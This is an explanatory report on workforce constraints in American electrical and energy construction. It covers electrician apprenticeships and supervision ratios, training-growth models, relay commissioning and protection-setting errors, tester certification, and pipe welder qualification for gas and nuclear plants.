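Most American electricians qualify through an apprenticeship of four or five years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, apprentices typically do about 2,000 hours of paid work a year and take classes in electrical theory, mathematics, blueprint reading, safety and the electrical code. Quartz reports that non-union programs usually take four years (8,000 hours on the job), while the standard IBEW program takes five (10,000 hours). Most states then require a license, which involves a test on the National Electrical Code and local rules.

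Lineworkers train for slightly less time than electricians. They reach journeyman level after three or four years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and certification is optional, though most need a commercial driver's license. Wisconsin's program takes four years and 7,360 hours on the job, according to WTCS's *Electric Line Worker Apprenticeship*. A union program in the Northeast, advertised in SHRM's *IBEW 1249-Electrician Outside Lineman- Upstate NY*, takes 7,000 hours over about three and a half years. Although lineworkers handle much higher voltages than most electricians, electricians train longer partly because they have to learn a wider range of work, from houses to factories.

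### How many apprentices a journeyman can supervise

States limit the number of apprentices per journeyman so that someone qualified can watch over them. Arkansas and Colorado allow up to three, according to a comparison of state laws published by the Maine Legislature. Connecticut allows one apprentice for each of a contractor's first three licensed workers, then requires three more licensed workers for every additional apprentice, so a firm there needs 24 licensed workers to hire ten apprentices. The same firm would need 28 under the rule in the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Apprenticeship ratios*.

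Some limits on how many apprentices a journeyman can supervise depend on experience. The New Hampshire Statutes' *Supervision of Apprentice Electricians* lets a journeyman supervise one apprentice in the first year after getting a license and two after that. The Department of Labor's *Bulletin 2006-02* contains a standard that also allows two, but the second apprentice must have completed at least 5,000 hours.

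Connecticut and New York have moved to relax their limits on how many apprentices contractors can hire. Since October 2025, Connecticut contractors have been able to apply to hire up to one apprentice per licensed worker, according to the state Department of Consumer Protection's *Ratio Relief*. They must show that the usual limit causes them undue hardship, Inside Investigator's *New ratio relief process used over 50 times* reports. New York's labor department proposed more flexible ratios in August 2026, Labor & Union Affairs reported.

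Nationally, the number of apprentices is well below what most of these rules allow. Natasha Sherwood told Congress that the 21,605 apprentices of Independent Electrical Contractors (IEC), a trade association, made up 15% of all electrician apprentices, which implies a total of about 144,000. BLS counts apprentices as electricians. Excluding them leaves about 677,000 electricians, or about five for every apprentice.

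The ratio of apprentices to qualified workers is higher among electrical contractors, who employ two-thirds of electricians. If they also employ nearly all the apprentices, they have roughly one apprentice for every three qualified workers. Contractors in Connecticut and Minnesota could therefore be close to the legal limit, while those in Colorado are probably well below theirs.

### How many apprentices finish

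*Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* (Srikanth, Baker and colleagues, 2024) tracked 335,212 construction apprentices who started between 2013 and 2023. By the end, 40.1% had left without finishing, 24.8% had finished and 35.0% were still enrolled. The paper gives a completion rate of "only around 25%", but this counts everyone still enrolled as not finishing. Among apprentices whose outcome was known, 38% finished. The true rate is probably higher still, because people who drop out tend to do so early, so most of the known outcomes for recent starters are dropouts.

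After adjusting for age, region and other differences, only apprentice elevator constructors were less likely to drop out than apprentice electricians. *Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study* (Rege, Vestal and colleagues, 2024) reports that 32% of union electrical apprentices do not complete the program, which means 68% do. Quartz cites a lower completion rate of 45%, from a study of registered apprenticeships by the research firm Mathematica.

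Rege and colleagues surveyed 2,011 current union construction apprentices and 149 who had dropped out. About half of those who dropped out did so in their first year, and the main reason they gave was low pay. Only 49% of them had a supportive mentor on the job, compared with 76% of current apprentices. The sample of dropouts is small and may not be representative, but employers can do something about both low pay and a lack of mentoring.

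### Instructors

CSIS calls the shortage of instructors arguably the most acute constraint on expanding training. Electricians with data center experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field, while teaching jobs often pay $50,000 to $70,000. Equipping a training center for AI data center work can cost another $5 million to $10 million.

Closing the pay gap for instructors would cost little per apprentice. Federal rules recommend at least 144 hours of classes a year for each apprentice, so an instructor who teaches 1,000 hours a year in classes of 20 could serve about 140 apprentices. Raising that instructor's pay by $40,000, the difference between the midpoints of CSIS's pay ranges, would cost less than $300 per apprentice per year. Union programs in Wisconsin spend $7,500 per apprentice per year, and non-union programs $1,200, according to a Midwest Economic Policy Institute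 study reported by WisBusiness. The shortage of instructors looks more like a funding problem than a fixed limit, although few people know the newest equipment well enough to teach it.

### How fast training allows the trade to grow

Training new journeymen requires existing ones, which limits how fast their number can grow. In a simple model of this limit, the number of journeymen, J, grows at a steady rate g, and each journeyman supervises *a* apprentices. Training takes T years, a share c of apprentices finish, and a share d of journeymen leave each year.

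There are *a*J apprentices at any time, and they are the people who started during the last T years. Because each year's intake is larger than the one before, the current intake is *a*Jg/(1 − e^(−gT)) a year. The group finishing now started T years ago, when the intake was smaller by a factor of e^(gT), and only a share c of them qualify. The number of new journeymen per year is therefore *a*cJg/(e^(gT) − 1). These people must replace those who leave, dJ, and also supply the growth, gJ. Dividing by J gives:

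g + d = a·c·g / (e^(gT) − 1)

When growth is close to zero, the right-hand side is simply *a*c/T. The trade can grow only if this is larger than d.

The input d is the hardest to estimate. In its projections for 2024 to 2034, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 3.2% of electricians to leave the labor force each year and another 5.4% to change occupation, or 8.5% in all after rounding. The 8.5% figure is too high for this model because it includes apprentices who quit and electricians promoted to supervisor, while 3.2% is too low because some journeymen leave for other work. The table gives the growth rate at both values.

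| Case | a | c | T | Growth if 8.5% leave | Growth if 3.2% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's number of apprentices | 0.21 | 0.68 | 5 | −5% | About 0% |
| One apprentice per journeyman | 1 | 0.68 | 5 | 4% | 8% |
| Same, with Mathematica's completion rate | 1 | 0.45 | 5 | Under 1% | 5% |
| Same as second row, four-year training | 1 | 0.68 | 4 | 6% | 10% |
| Two apprentices per journeyman | 2 | 0.68 | 5 | 12% | 15% |
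| One apprentice, two-year training | 1 | 0.68 | 2 | 19% | 23% |

Taking on more apprentices expands the workforce faster than cutting a year from their training. If 8.5% of electricians leave each year, going from one apprentice per journeyman to two raises annual growth from 4% to 12%, while shortening the program to four years raises it only to 6%. The lineworker workforce could grow somewhat faster. If lineworker apprentices complete training as often as union electrical apprentices, a three-and-a-half-year program with one apprentice per journeyman allows growth of about 9% a year, even with 7.5% of lineworkers leaving each year.

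The first row implies about 20,000 new journeymen a year, and a separate estimate is similar. Construction Executive's *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Program Enrollment Up 60%, Growing Faster Than Unions* reports that 324,000 construction apprentices produced 40,000 completers in fiscal 2025. At the same rate, 144,000 electrician apprentices would produce about 18,000. This is roughly enough to replace retirees, so the growth that BLS expects must come partly from people the model leaves out, who learn in other ways, such as technical school, work as a helper or a contractor's own training program.

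It also assumes that apprentices who drop out keep their places for the full five years. If they left after one year on average and employers replaced them immediately, the same number of places would produce about a third more journeymen.

The growth rates apply only once the larger classes begin to graduate, four or five years after the expansion starts. But apprentices work while they learn. Going from one apprentice per five qualified electricians to one per electrician would add about 530,000 trainees, equal to nearly two-thirds of the trade's current workforce. A rapid expansion would therefore add many beginners years before it added more qualified electricians to supervise them.

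Keeping existing electricians could help much sooner than training new ones. BLS expects about 46,000 electricians a year to move to other occupations, more than twice the number who finish apprenticeships. If a quarter of them stayed, the trade would keep more than 11,000 people each year, though some would be apprentices. Higher pay might persuade some to stay and bring back journeymen who have already left. This casts doubt on an analysis, quoted by Quartz, which claims that no wage increase can "meaningfully expand the supply of journeymen in the near term".

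### Ways to shorten training

Credit for experience may shorten an apprenticeship for veterans and construction workers who have done electrical work, but not for complete beginners. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries requires programs to credit certain specialty electricians, such as those certified for residential work, with 4,000 hours. That is half of an 8,000-hour program, or about two years. In the survey by Rege and colleagues, 35% of union apprentices had such experience. They had already worked as construction wiremen or construction electricians, which are union grades for people who have not completed an apprenticeship.

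Federal rules let programs advance apprentices for demonstrating skills instead of completing a fixed number of hours. Programs based on time need only 2,000 hours to qualify for federal registration. State licensing is the harder obstacle. Many states require about 8,000 hours before a person can take the journeyman test, so a fast learner could finish a competency-based program and still have to wait for a license.

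Working longer weeks can shorten training where the only time requirement is a number of hours. An apprentice who works 55 hours a week for 50 weeks a year completes 8,000 hours in just under three years. This doesn't help in states that also require a minimum number of years, and tired apprentices may learn less per hour.

**Simulators and online classes.** Google has developed virtual-reality training modules with NECA and the Electrical Training Alliance, which supports union apprenticeships. According to Quartz, the IBEW has a four-year program, federally approved in 2023, that moves classes online but keeps the same number of hours on the job. Classes take up only about 7% of an apprentice's training time at the recommended 144 hours a year. Simulators could make practice safer and perhaps reduce dropout, but they will not shorten training much unless licensing boards count simulator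 time as work experience.

Narrower credentials and more helpers could shorten training. A person can learn to pull cable or assemble identical racks of conduit without learning to wire a house. Building a data center means repeating these tasks thousands of times, so they suit people with a few weeks of training. The United States has little experience with this approach at scale. BLS counted only 66,600 electricians' helpers in 2024, about one for every twelve electricians.

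Raising the number of helpers per journeyman from one to three would cut the number of journeymen needed by 40%, while increasing the total workforce by a fifth, if a helper did half as much work as a journeyman and supervision took none of the journeyman's time. For the 900 person-years of electrical work that CSIS estimates a 1-gigawatt data center requires, journeymen would supply 360 person-years instead of 600. Supervision time and tasks that helpers may not legally do would reduce the saving.

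### Company programs and federal policy

Meta has committed $115 million to America's Workforce Academy, which offers four weeks of paid training and a guaranteed job at one of its data center construction sites. BlackRock, the investment company, has committed $100 million to training in the skilled trades. An earlier Meta program for fiber installers drew 35,000 applications in its first week, according to *AI is great if you're an electrician* (Snow, 2026). This suggests that recruits are easy to find, at least for short, paid courses, but it doesn't show how many finish or how much supervision they need afterwards.

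Google's grant to the Electrical Training Alliance supports ordinary apprenticeships. The company's *Powering a New Era of American Innovation* (Porat, Kurian and colleagues, 2025) set a target of 30,000 new apprentices and further training for 100,000 existing electricians by 2030. Google described this as potentially a 70% increase in the "electrical workforce pipeline". The 70% may be based on NECA's figure of 7,000 new electricians a year, which the paper applies to the whole country. The 30,000 new apprentices would be an increase of about a fifth on the 144,000 in training.

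Google's grant is reportedly $10 million, or $77 for each person it aims to reach. At the Wisconsin rate for union programs, training 30,000 apprentices for four years would cost $900 million. The grant pays for better teaching materials, and the industry will have to pay for nearly all the training. Google is also putting $50 million into a wider fund that aims to train more than 300,000 workers, or about $165 each.

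Established apprenticeships have better-documented results. Between 2020 and 2025, enrollment in construction apprenticeships rose 60% in non-union programs and 21% in union ones, and the number of completers rose 47% and 19%, respectively. These figures imply that total enrollment grew by about 31%. CSIS's high case requires an expansion of at least 50% by 2030, which is faster than the recent pace, but not drastically. *Ford CEO Jim Farley says America is sleepwalking past its 'essential economy'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Brian Singer of Goldman Sachs suggested a similar increase in energy apprentices, from about 45,000 to between 65,000 and 70,000.

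Federal policy favors expanding job training. An April 2025 executive order set a goal of more than one million new active apprentices a year across all occupations. The AI Action Plan, published that July, directed the Department of Labor to identify priority occupations for AI infrastructure and expand registered apprenticeships in them. A 2025 law also opened Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to job training courses of 8 to 15 weeks starting in July 2026, so four-week courses like Meta's don't qualify. None of these measures changes the hours that states require for an electrician's license.

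### Wartime shipyards

Shipbuilding during the Second World War is the main American precedent for replacing long training with short courses. Employment in shipyards rose from under 200,000 in 1940 to about 1.5 million in 1943, and most recruits had never built a ship. Managers divided the work of skilled trades into narrow jobs that people could learn in weeks. Crews assembled large sections on the ground and turned them so that welders could work facing downward, the easiest position to learn. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the ship.

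The best-known product was the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, and American yards built more than 2,700 of them. Early ones took more than a million hours of labor each, but by 1944 the average was around half a million. The time from the start of construction to delivery fell from about eight months for the first ship to an average of about six weeks in 1943.

Short training was only one reason for the improvement. In a 2001 study of the program, the economist Peter Thompson found that heavy investment in yards and equipment explained much of the gain in productivity, and that some of the gain came at the expense of quality. A Navy board reported in 1946 that 970 of the 4,694 welded merchant ships it examined had suffered fractures, and that eight had been lost. The board blamed steel that became brittle in the cold and weak points created by both design and workmanship, so better-trained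 welders would have prevented only some of the fractures.

Large data centers resemble the shipyards in that crews install the same equipment again and again. A company that builds many identical halls can teach one crew to hang cable trays and another to mount panels. Work in an existing substation is poorly suited to this approach because the layout varies and some of the equipment is live.

### The dispute over full training

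Unions argue that a full apprenticeship makes workers safer and more productive. NABTU (2025), the federation of North American building trades unions, cites research finding that union construction workers are 14% more productive than non-union ones and that union projects cost 4% less. These figures do not isolate the effect of training, because union and non-union firms also differ in the projects they build and the workers they attract.

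The safety argument is strongest for supervision. The Canadian province of Manitoba adopted a limit of one apprentice per journeyman in 2000, a year after an apprentice working alone was electrocuted. A later government allowed two in 2020, and its successor agreed to restore the old limit, according to the IBEW. The death is evidence that apprentices need supervision, but it doesn't show that one apprentice per journeyman is safer than two.

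Broad training also protects workers when a boom ends. Quartz reports that the data center project in Abilene must keep only 57 permanent employees. A journeyman who helped build it can move on to factories or houses, but someone who learned only to pull cable there may have to start again. Licensing boards also have reason to insist on broad training, because an ordinary license lets its holder do many kinds of electrical work, often where no one else on site can check it. Washington State has gone further than most by replacing its five routes to certification with apprenticeship alone.

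Contractors' associations want simpler rules. ABC Virginia wants the Department of Labor to streamline apprenticeship regulations and reward programs that perform well. Contractors and unions both have a financial interest in the rules. Contractors save money by using more low-paid trainees, while limits on trainees protect journeymen's wages and help union firms compete. The IBEW praised Manitoba's limit for letting unions compete on equal terms as well as for improving safety.

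Full training is hardest to justify for repetitive work that someone else can easily check. A supervisor can see a badly bent conduit and have it replaced the same day. But a loose connection inside a panel can look fine, pass a brief test and overheat months later. It makes sense to leave that work to people with more training or to check every connection separately.

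## Why are commissioning and protection engineers a limit of their own?

Relay technicians and commissioning engineers test new equipment, mostly after the other trades have finished. They rely on protection engineers to calculate the settings that determine when each relay trips its breaker. Hiring more electricians does little to speed up this work.

### From the last bolt to energization

Technicians start by testing each piece of equipment separately. On a transformer, they apply a high direct-current voltage between the windings and the grounded tank to measure the insulation's resistance. A low reading can reveal moisture, contamination or damage, according to EEPower's *Substation Commissioning and Testing*. Technicians often compare the readings after one minute and ten minutes, because the resistance keeps rising in dry, clean insulation but hardly changes in wet insulation.

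They then check the turns ratio by applying a low voltage to one winding and measuring the voltage on the other. If the transformer is designed to reduce voltage tenfold, 100 volts on one side should produce very close to 10 volts on the other. A different result can mean that turns have shorted together or that someone has miswired the tap changer, which adjusts the ratio.

Technicians measure the resistance across a breaker's closed contacts, since dirty or misaligned contacts overheat. They also time how long each of the three poles takes to open, because a slow pole keeps feeding a fault after the others have stopped. Then they open and close the breaker from every control point.

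Relays cannot take the full current of a power line, so instrument transformers scale it down to a few amps. Technicians check the ratio and the polarity, which determines the current direction the relay measures. Polarity is especially important for differential relays, which compare the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. If 400 amps enter and 400 leave, the difference is zero. If one instrument transformer is connected backward, the relay adds the two currents and gets 800 amps, so it can trip a healthy power transformer once the load is high enough.

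Some of these mistakes get past the tests. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate power transmission, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid. Their *Joint Review of Protection System Commissioning Programs* (2021) lists wrong ratios, reversed polarity and outputs left short-circuited as common errors in current transformers. Technicians short the output while they work because an open circuit there can produce dangerous voltages, but if they forget to remove the short, the relay gets no signal. NERC's *Verification of AC Quantities During Protection System Design and Commissioning* (2020) describes a utility that had to rewire relays already in service because a connection was missing.

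Next, technicians compare the relay's settings and software version with the engineer's file. In a secondary injection test, they feed simulated fault currents into the relay's terminals to see whether it responds at the right current and after the right delay. This test bypasses the instrument transformers and their wiring. In a primary injection test, technicians drive current through the main conductor, so the test includes the transformers and wiring and can expose a wrong ratio or reversed connection before the equipment carries any load. These site tests are still needed after factory testing. Schneider Electric's *Relay Commissioning* warns that installation creates new opportunities for error even when the factory has tested the system thoroughly.

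The crew must then confirm that the relay's signal opens the right breaker. Technicians operate contacts, pull fuses and move switches one at a time, and often highlight each path on the drawing after checking it. They look for unwanted responses as well as missing ones, since a stray connection can trip a breaker that should stay closed.

Some relays protect a line by exchanging signals between its two ends. To test them, a crew at each end uses satellite clocks to inject matching fault currents at the same instant. This can catch communication problems that neither crew would find alone. FERC and NERC cite a 345-kilovolt line that tripped for a fault outside its own section because signals were delayed on a route that crossed three digital networks.

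Finally, operators energize the equipment, usually without load at first. Once it carries load, technicians check that the voltages and currents at the relays have the expected size and phase angle. FERC and NERC do not consider equipment fully commissioned until it passes these checks. The checks require enough current for an accurate measurement, so in a data center that fills up slowly, they may come well after energization.

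### Two relays on one feeder

A relay should trip quickly enough to limit damage without cutting off more customers than necessary. Suppose relay A controls the breaker where a feeder leaves a substation, and relay B controls another breaker halfway along. A fault beyond B draws 2,000 amps through both breakers. B should trip first, because that keeps the power on for customers on the first half of the feeder. A should trip only if B fails to stop the fault.

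Many relays of this kind follow a standard curve on which the delay gets shorter as the current rises:

t = M × 0.14 / ((I/P)^0.02 − 1)

The delay t is in seconds, I is the current, P is the pickup (the current above which the relay starts timing), and M is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. With a pickup of 200 amps and a multiplier of 0.10, B trips after 0.30 seconds. With a pickup of 500 amps and a multiplier of 0.12, A trips after 0.60 seconds. The 0.3-second gap gives B's breaker time to open and allows for small errors in timing and measurement.

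| Relay A | A's delay | B's delay | Result of a fault beyond B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 s | 0.30 s | Only B trips |
| Multiplier of 0.02 instead of 0.12 | 0.10 s | 0.30 s | A trips first and the whole feeder loses power |
| Multiplier of 0.21 instead of 0.12 | 1.05 s | 0.30 s | Only B trips, but A is now a slow backup |
| Instrument transformer gives twice the right current | 0.40 s | 0.30 s | A may trip as well |

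The multiplier of 0.21 could go unnoticed for years, because faults beyond B still clear normally. But for a fault between A and B, relay A would take 75% longer to trip, and the fault would release about 75% more heat.

In the last case, the settings are correct and the relay would pass a secondary injection test, so only a check of the instrument transformer would reveal the problem. Relay A would also start timing whenever the load rose above 250 amps, so it could cut off the feeder on an ordinary hot afternoon.

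High-voltage networks are harder to coordinate than this feeder because current can reach a fault from several directions. A new power plant increases the current that can flow into a nearby fault, so engineers may have to recalculate settings at neighboring substations that aren't otherwise part of the project.

### How often protection systems go wrong

A misoperation occurs when a protection system trips unnecessarily or fails to trip when it should. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations out of 19,370 operations across the North American grid in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. Misoperations contributed to 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analyzed for 2024.

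Human error caused 43% of the misoperations: 26% came from incorrect settings, 9% from errors that staff left behind after working on equipment, and 4% each from mistakes in design and in relay logic. The *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, attributes 41% of misoperations there to incorrect settings.

Better commissioning would have prevented some of these failures. FERC staff read utilities' descriptions of past misoperations and estimated that proper tests should have caught the cause of 18% to 36% of them. The same shares of 2024's misoperations would be about 200 to 390. The range is wide because staff had to rely on engineering judgment and on descriptions that varied in quality.

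Misoperation rates so far do not show that faster construction has overstretched testers. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations for the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%, compared with 4.55% for all of 2024. The number of misoperations was about the same as in an average quarter of 2024. These figures cover the whole grid, most of it built long ago, so they could hide a decline in the quality of new work.

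### A workforce of about 20,000

The federal government counts relay technicians together with people who repair power plant and substation equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical and Electronics Installers and Repairers* puts the group at 20,900 jobs in 2025, or about one for every 39 electricians. It projects 22,900 jobs by 2035, an increase of 10%, or an average of 200 a year.

Many of these people maintain existing equipment and are not available for new projects. Of the 24,790 counted in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, 14,360 worked for electric power companies and only 1,480 for companies that build utility systems. The category also leaves out people who commission new equipment. Protection engineers count as electrical engineers, and some of the technicians who test data centers probably count as engineering technicians.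 The figure of 20,900 is therefore only a rough guide to how many people can commission a substation or data center.

The group has grown slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* gives 20,040 jobs. Compared with the 2023 figure, which comes from the same survey, that implies growth of about 1% a year over two decades. The 2025 figure comes from a different series, so the lower number does not show a decline.

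Independent testing companies often certify their technicians through NETA, the InterNational Electrical Testing Association. The certification has four levels, and trainees start at Level 1. NETA's *Technician Certification* requires two years of related experience, 40 hours of safety training, 160 hours of electrical training and an exam for Level 2. Two or more years of technical education can replace one year of that experience. A Level 2 assistant still generally needs direct supervision from someone at Level 3 or 4.

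Earlier editions of NETA's standard required five years of experience for Level 3 technicians and ten for Level 4. A Level 3 technician can supervise others, take responsibility for their safety and switch power, according to O*NET OnLine's *ETT Certified Technician Level III*. Level 4 technicians run large projects with several crews and carry out complex investigations.

Utilities set their own qualifications for commissioning staff. FERC and NERC surveyed eight utilities and found that some required formal courses, while others relied on experience alone. Two required a licensed professional engineer to lead commissioning. At some, qualifying as a commissioning lead could take years and involved classes, supervised work, a proficiency test and interviews.

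### Why the group grows slowly

NETA's *Exam Preparation* says that candidates for testing work must first get a job with an accredited company, so the number of trainees those companies hire limits how many people can enter the field. Many relay technicians start as electricians, so some of the most capable recruits have already completed an apprenticeship. Each one who moves into testing leaves construction crews with one fewer experienced electrician.

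Engineers learn much of this work in operating substations, where a mistake can black out customers or kill someone. Trainees need an experienced person beside them and have to wait for suitable jobs. One utility in the survey by FERC and NERC gives new contractors simple projects first and harder ones as they prove themselves.

Even with the need for supervision, the number of qualified technicians could grow much faster than the 1% a year that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects. If a technician takes five years to reach Level 3, each qualified technician trains one other person, and completion and departure rates match those of union electricians, the number could grow by 4% to 8% a year. Employers would have to hire trainees about five years before they needed more qualified technicians, because someone who joined in 2026 would reach Level 3 in about 2031.

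Experienced people are also hard to replace because the work carries personal responsibility. Someone has to sign the commissioning checklist, and the utility keeps it with the test results, so investigators can review both if a breaker later fails to open. A beginner can start pulling cable within days, but few managers would accept a beginner's signature as grounds for energizing a substation.

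Companies could use fewer people by having the installation crew test its own work. Four of the eight utilities allowed this, but FERC and NERC recommend separate testers because installers may assume they did the work correctly. If the roles are separate, electricians who finish early cannot take over the testing.

### Evidence of delays

There is little published evidence that projects waited for testers in 2025 or 2026. Federal employment data and NERC's misoperation reports do not record how long finished equipment waits for a crew. Technology companies' complaints, such as Microsoft's, are about electrical workers in general. Ndusorouwa's *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (2026), a July update on a NERC working group, lists "compressed timelines" among the protection issues that large new loads raise, but describes no delayed project.

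The argument that testers limit construction therefore rests mainly on where their work falls in the schedule. When cable work finishes two weeks late, the testers either start two weeks late or have less time. Projects inside existing substations have less room to adjust, because the grid operator must approve each outage. A crew that is unavailable on the agreed date may have to wait for another approved date.

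Pay data give mixed evidence of a shortage. Relay and substation repairers earned a median of $103,020 in May 2025, 63% more than electricians. Their median pay had risen 6.6% in two years, or about 3.3% a year, only slightly faster than the 3% rise for all occupations in the latest year. In 2023, repairers at utility construction companies earned an average of $75,160, about a quarter less than those at power companies. If construction companies had been desperate for these workers, they would probably have offered more, but the data center boom has grown since then.

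A developer in a hurry could afford far higher pay. If a data center costs $1 billion and financing costs 10% a year, each idle week costs about $1.9 million. Ten technicians at the median salary together earn about $20,000 a week. Paying them five times as much would add $80,000, which would be worthwhile even if it saved only a few hours. As with the electricians in Abilene, a bidding war would probably hurt other employers, in this case utilities that need the same people for maintenance.

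### What automation leaves for people on site

Standard settings save the most work where a company builds the same thing repeatedly. An engineer can design the relay logic for one data center hall and reuse it in the next twenty. The pickup current and time delay may still have to change, because the available fault current depends on the local grid. A technician must also confirm on site that each relay has the right settings file and that its instrument transformers match those settings.

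**Digital substations.** A conventional substation carries each measurement to the control building on its own copper wires. In a digital substation, devices in the yard convert measurements into data and send them over a fiber-optic network, usually under the international standard IEC 61850. This removes many of the connections that electricians would have to make and technicians would have to check one by one. Someone still has to test the instrument transformers, confirm that the breaker opens, and check the network and its clocks.

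Utilities also have to work out how existing reliability rules apply to digital equipment. Ndusorouwa reported that the NERC group was writing a reference document on this and planned to have a final draft ready for its own review by the end of 2026. Digital substations could worsen the shortage of experienced people before they reduce the work, because they need technicians who understand data networks as well as relays.

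Automated test sets can run a long series of simulated faults without anyone entering each one by hand. They also make testing more thorough, since a hurried technician has less reason to skip a case. One utility in the FERC and NERC survey had tested only faults on all three phases together and faults between a single phase and ground, which could leave errors on the other two phases undetected.

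But automated testing may not save much more time, because it is already common. Some utilities in that 2021 survey required contractors to use computerized test routines with approved templates. People must still isolate the relay from working equipment, connect the leads, investigate failures and put everything back. Utilities log temporary wires and switch positions for this last step because one forgotten change can cause a misoperation.

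AI that drafts relay settings could reduce protection engineers' work more than technicians'. According to Ndusorouwa, the Electric Power Research Institute is studying an AI tool that develops these settings from a substation's one-line diagram, a simplified map of its circuits. In mid-2026, the NERC group was still discussing possible uses and had assigned a few members to write a short paper.

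The task suits AI because engineers can check the result by simulating thousands of faults on a model of the grid. Using AI for this task also addresses the biggest source of human error. In NERC's figures for 2024, settings, logic and design errors caused 34% of misoperations, compared with 9% for errors that staff left behind in the field. Better drafting would not prevent all incorrect settings, since some may have been correct in the engineer's file but not in the relay.

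An AI tool can also produce a correct calculation from an inaccurate drawing. In one case that FERC and NERC describe, workers at a power plant followed outdated drawings and connected a replacement relay to the wrong cable, which later caused a false trip. Someone has to compare the drawings with the equipment before anyone relies on the settings or the simulated tests. If AI did more of the calculation, experienced engineers could spend more time reviewing results from several sites, but each site would still need a qualified person to isolate the equipment, run the physical tests and restore the circuits.

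## Do certified pipe welders limit gas plants, pipelines and nuclear plants?

Gas and nuclear plants also depend on welders who can join pipe that carries steam, fuel gas or reactor coolant under high pressure. A shortage of these welders can delay a particular plant, but there is little evidence that it held back American gas projects in 2025 or 2026. Builders complained first about turbines, and later about a general lack of contractors and crews.

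Pipe is harder to weld than most factory products because it usually stays still while the welder moves around it. The welder works from above at the top of the joint, from the side partway down and from below at the bottom, usually with no access to the inside. The first layer of metal, called the root pass, has to melt through to the inner edge all the way around. In a pipe that carries steam at more than 500°C, a small gap there can grow into a crack over years of heating and cooling.

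### How a welder qualifies

Power plant builders mostly test welders under Section IX of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code, while pipeline companies mostly use American Petroleum Institute (API) Standard 1104. Both codes require two kinds of test, according to *Part 192 Welding Regulations* (2021), a training course from PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety agency. A procedure test shows that a given combination of steel, filler metal and technique produces a sound joint, and a welder test shows that a particular person can carry out that procedure.

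The National Certified Pipe Welding Bureau's *General Instructions for Testing Welders* (1991) describes the ASME welder test. The welder usually joins two short pieces of pipe fixed at a 45-degree angle, called the 6G position. A welder who passes in this position may weld in all others. An independent observer confirms the welder's identity, the filler metal and the pipe size, then looks for cracks and places where the metal did not fuse. A laboratory cuts four strips across the joint and bends each into a U. The welder fails if any strip opens up by more than an eighth of an inch. For most metals, an X-ray can replace the bend test.

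Passing a test qualifies a welder for only a certain range of work. A test on pipe at least 2⅞ inches across does not qualify the welder to make the same kind of joint on pipe smaller than that. A new welding process, a different group of filler metals or a switch from welding upward to welding downward also requires a new test. The code lets welders move between most kinds of steel, but plant owners often want a separate test on the chromium alloys used in pipes for the hottest steam. If a welder doesn't use a process for six months, the qualification for it lapses, though one successful sample weld renews it.

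The API standard includes a broader, two-part test. The welder first joins two pipes end to end, then marks out, cuts and welds a branch onto the side of another pipe. According to PHMSA, a welder who passes both parts on 12¾-inch pipe is qualified for every diameter and must retest only if the welding process, direction or filler metal changes.

Contractors supervise these tests and sign the records, so a welder who changes employers often has to test again. Retesting usually takes a day or two, while an electrician needs years to get a license. Neither code requires a minimum number of hours of experience, so a fast learner can qualify as soon as their welds pass.

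### Inspection and repair

Inspectors use X-rays, gamma rays or ultrasound to look for hidden flaws in welds. Other trades have to stay clear while an inspector uses a radiation source, so crews often schedule this work at night. Ultrasonic scanning avoids the interruption but needs a technician who can interpret the signals.

Federal rules for gas pipelines (eCFR) set the share of welds that companies must inspect. The shares below apply to pipelines whose pressure stresses the pipe wall to at least 20% of the steel's rated minimum strength, with exceptions for small pipes and small jobs. A pipeline made from 40-foot lengths has 132 welds per mile.

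| Where the pipeline runs | Share of each day's welds to inspect | Welds in 100 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Few buildings nearby | At least 10% | 1,320 |
| More buildings nearby | At least 15% | 1,980 |
| Populated areas, major river crossings, road and rail corridors | 100%, or at least 90% where full testing is impracticable | 11,880 to 13,200 |

The sample must include some of each welder's work from each day, except for welders who work away from the main crew. Companies must also inspect every weld that ties one section into another.

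To repair a bad weld, a welder grinds away the flaw until only sound metal is left and fills the gap, and an inspector checks the weld again. On land, the crew must cut out the whole weld if a crack is longer than 8% of the weld's length. If inspectors checked all 13,200 welds and rejected 3%, there would be about 400 repairs. A separate crew can make most of them while the main crew moves on, so one bad weld seldom stops construction.

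The startup team can't pressure-test a gas plant's main steam line until crews repair any failed welds. Many of these lines are made of steel with 9% chromium, which crews must heat before welding, then heat again to about 750°C afterward and cool slowly. A repair that takes a few hours on ordinary steel can take two or three days on this steel.

### Gas plants and reactors

Factories make most of the welds inside a combined-cycle plant's boiler. Site crews join the boiler sections, then connect them to the steam turbine, the feedwater pumps and the condenser. They also weld the fuel line to the gas turbine.

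Builders rarely publish weld counts, so this estimate is rough. If a 1-gigawatt plant needs 10,000 site welds, each taking an average of eight hours of a welder's time, the welding takes 80,000 hours, or 40 person-years. That is less than 1% of the 4,700 person-years that EPA's estimate implies for the whole plant. Building 50 gigawatts of these plants over five years would occupy 400 welders, or 1,600 if the plants needed twice as many welds and each took twice as long. Pipefitters probably put in more hours than the welders.

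Nuclear welders take the same ASME test but work under additional rules. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance calls for a test on a mock-up when an obstacle leaves the welder only about a foot of space around the joint. Builders must trace pipe and filler metal back to the manufacturer, record who made each weld, and stop at agreed points so an independent inspector can check the work. The pipe trades' union, the United Association (UA), offers 84 weld tests and a separate nuclear mechanic program.

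The most critical welds in a reactor are few. In the AP1000, the design used at Vogtle in Georgia, 12 welds connect the six large pipes of the main coolant loops to the reactor vessel, steam generators and pumps. Thousands of other welds join the steam lines, emergency cooling systems and smaller pipes.

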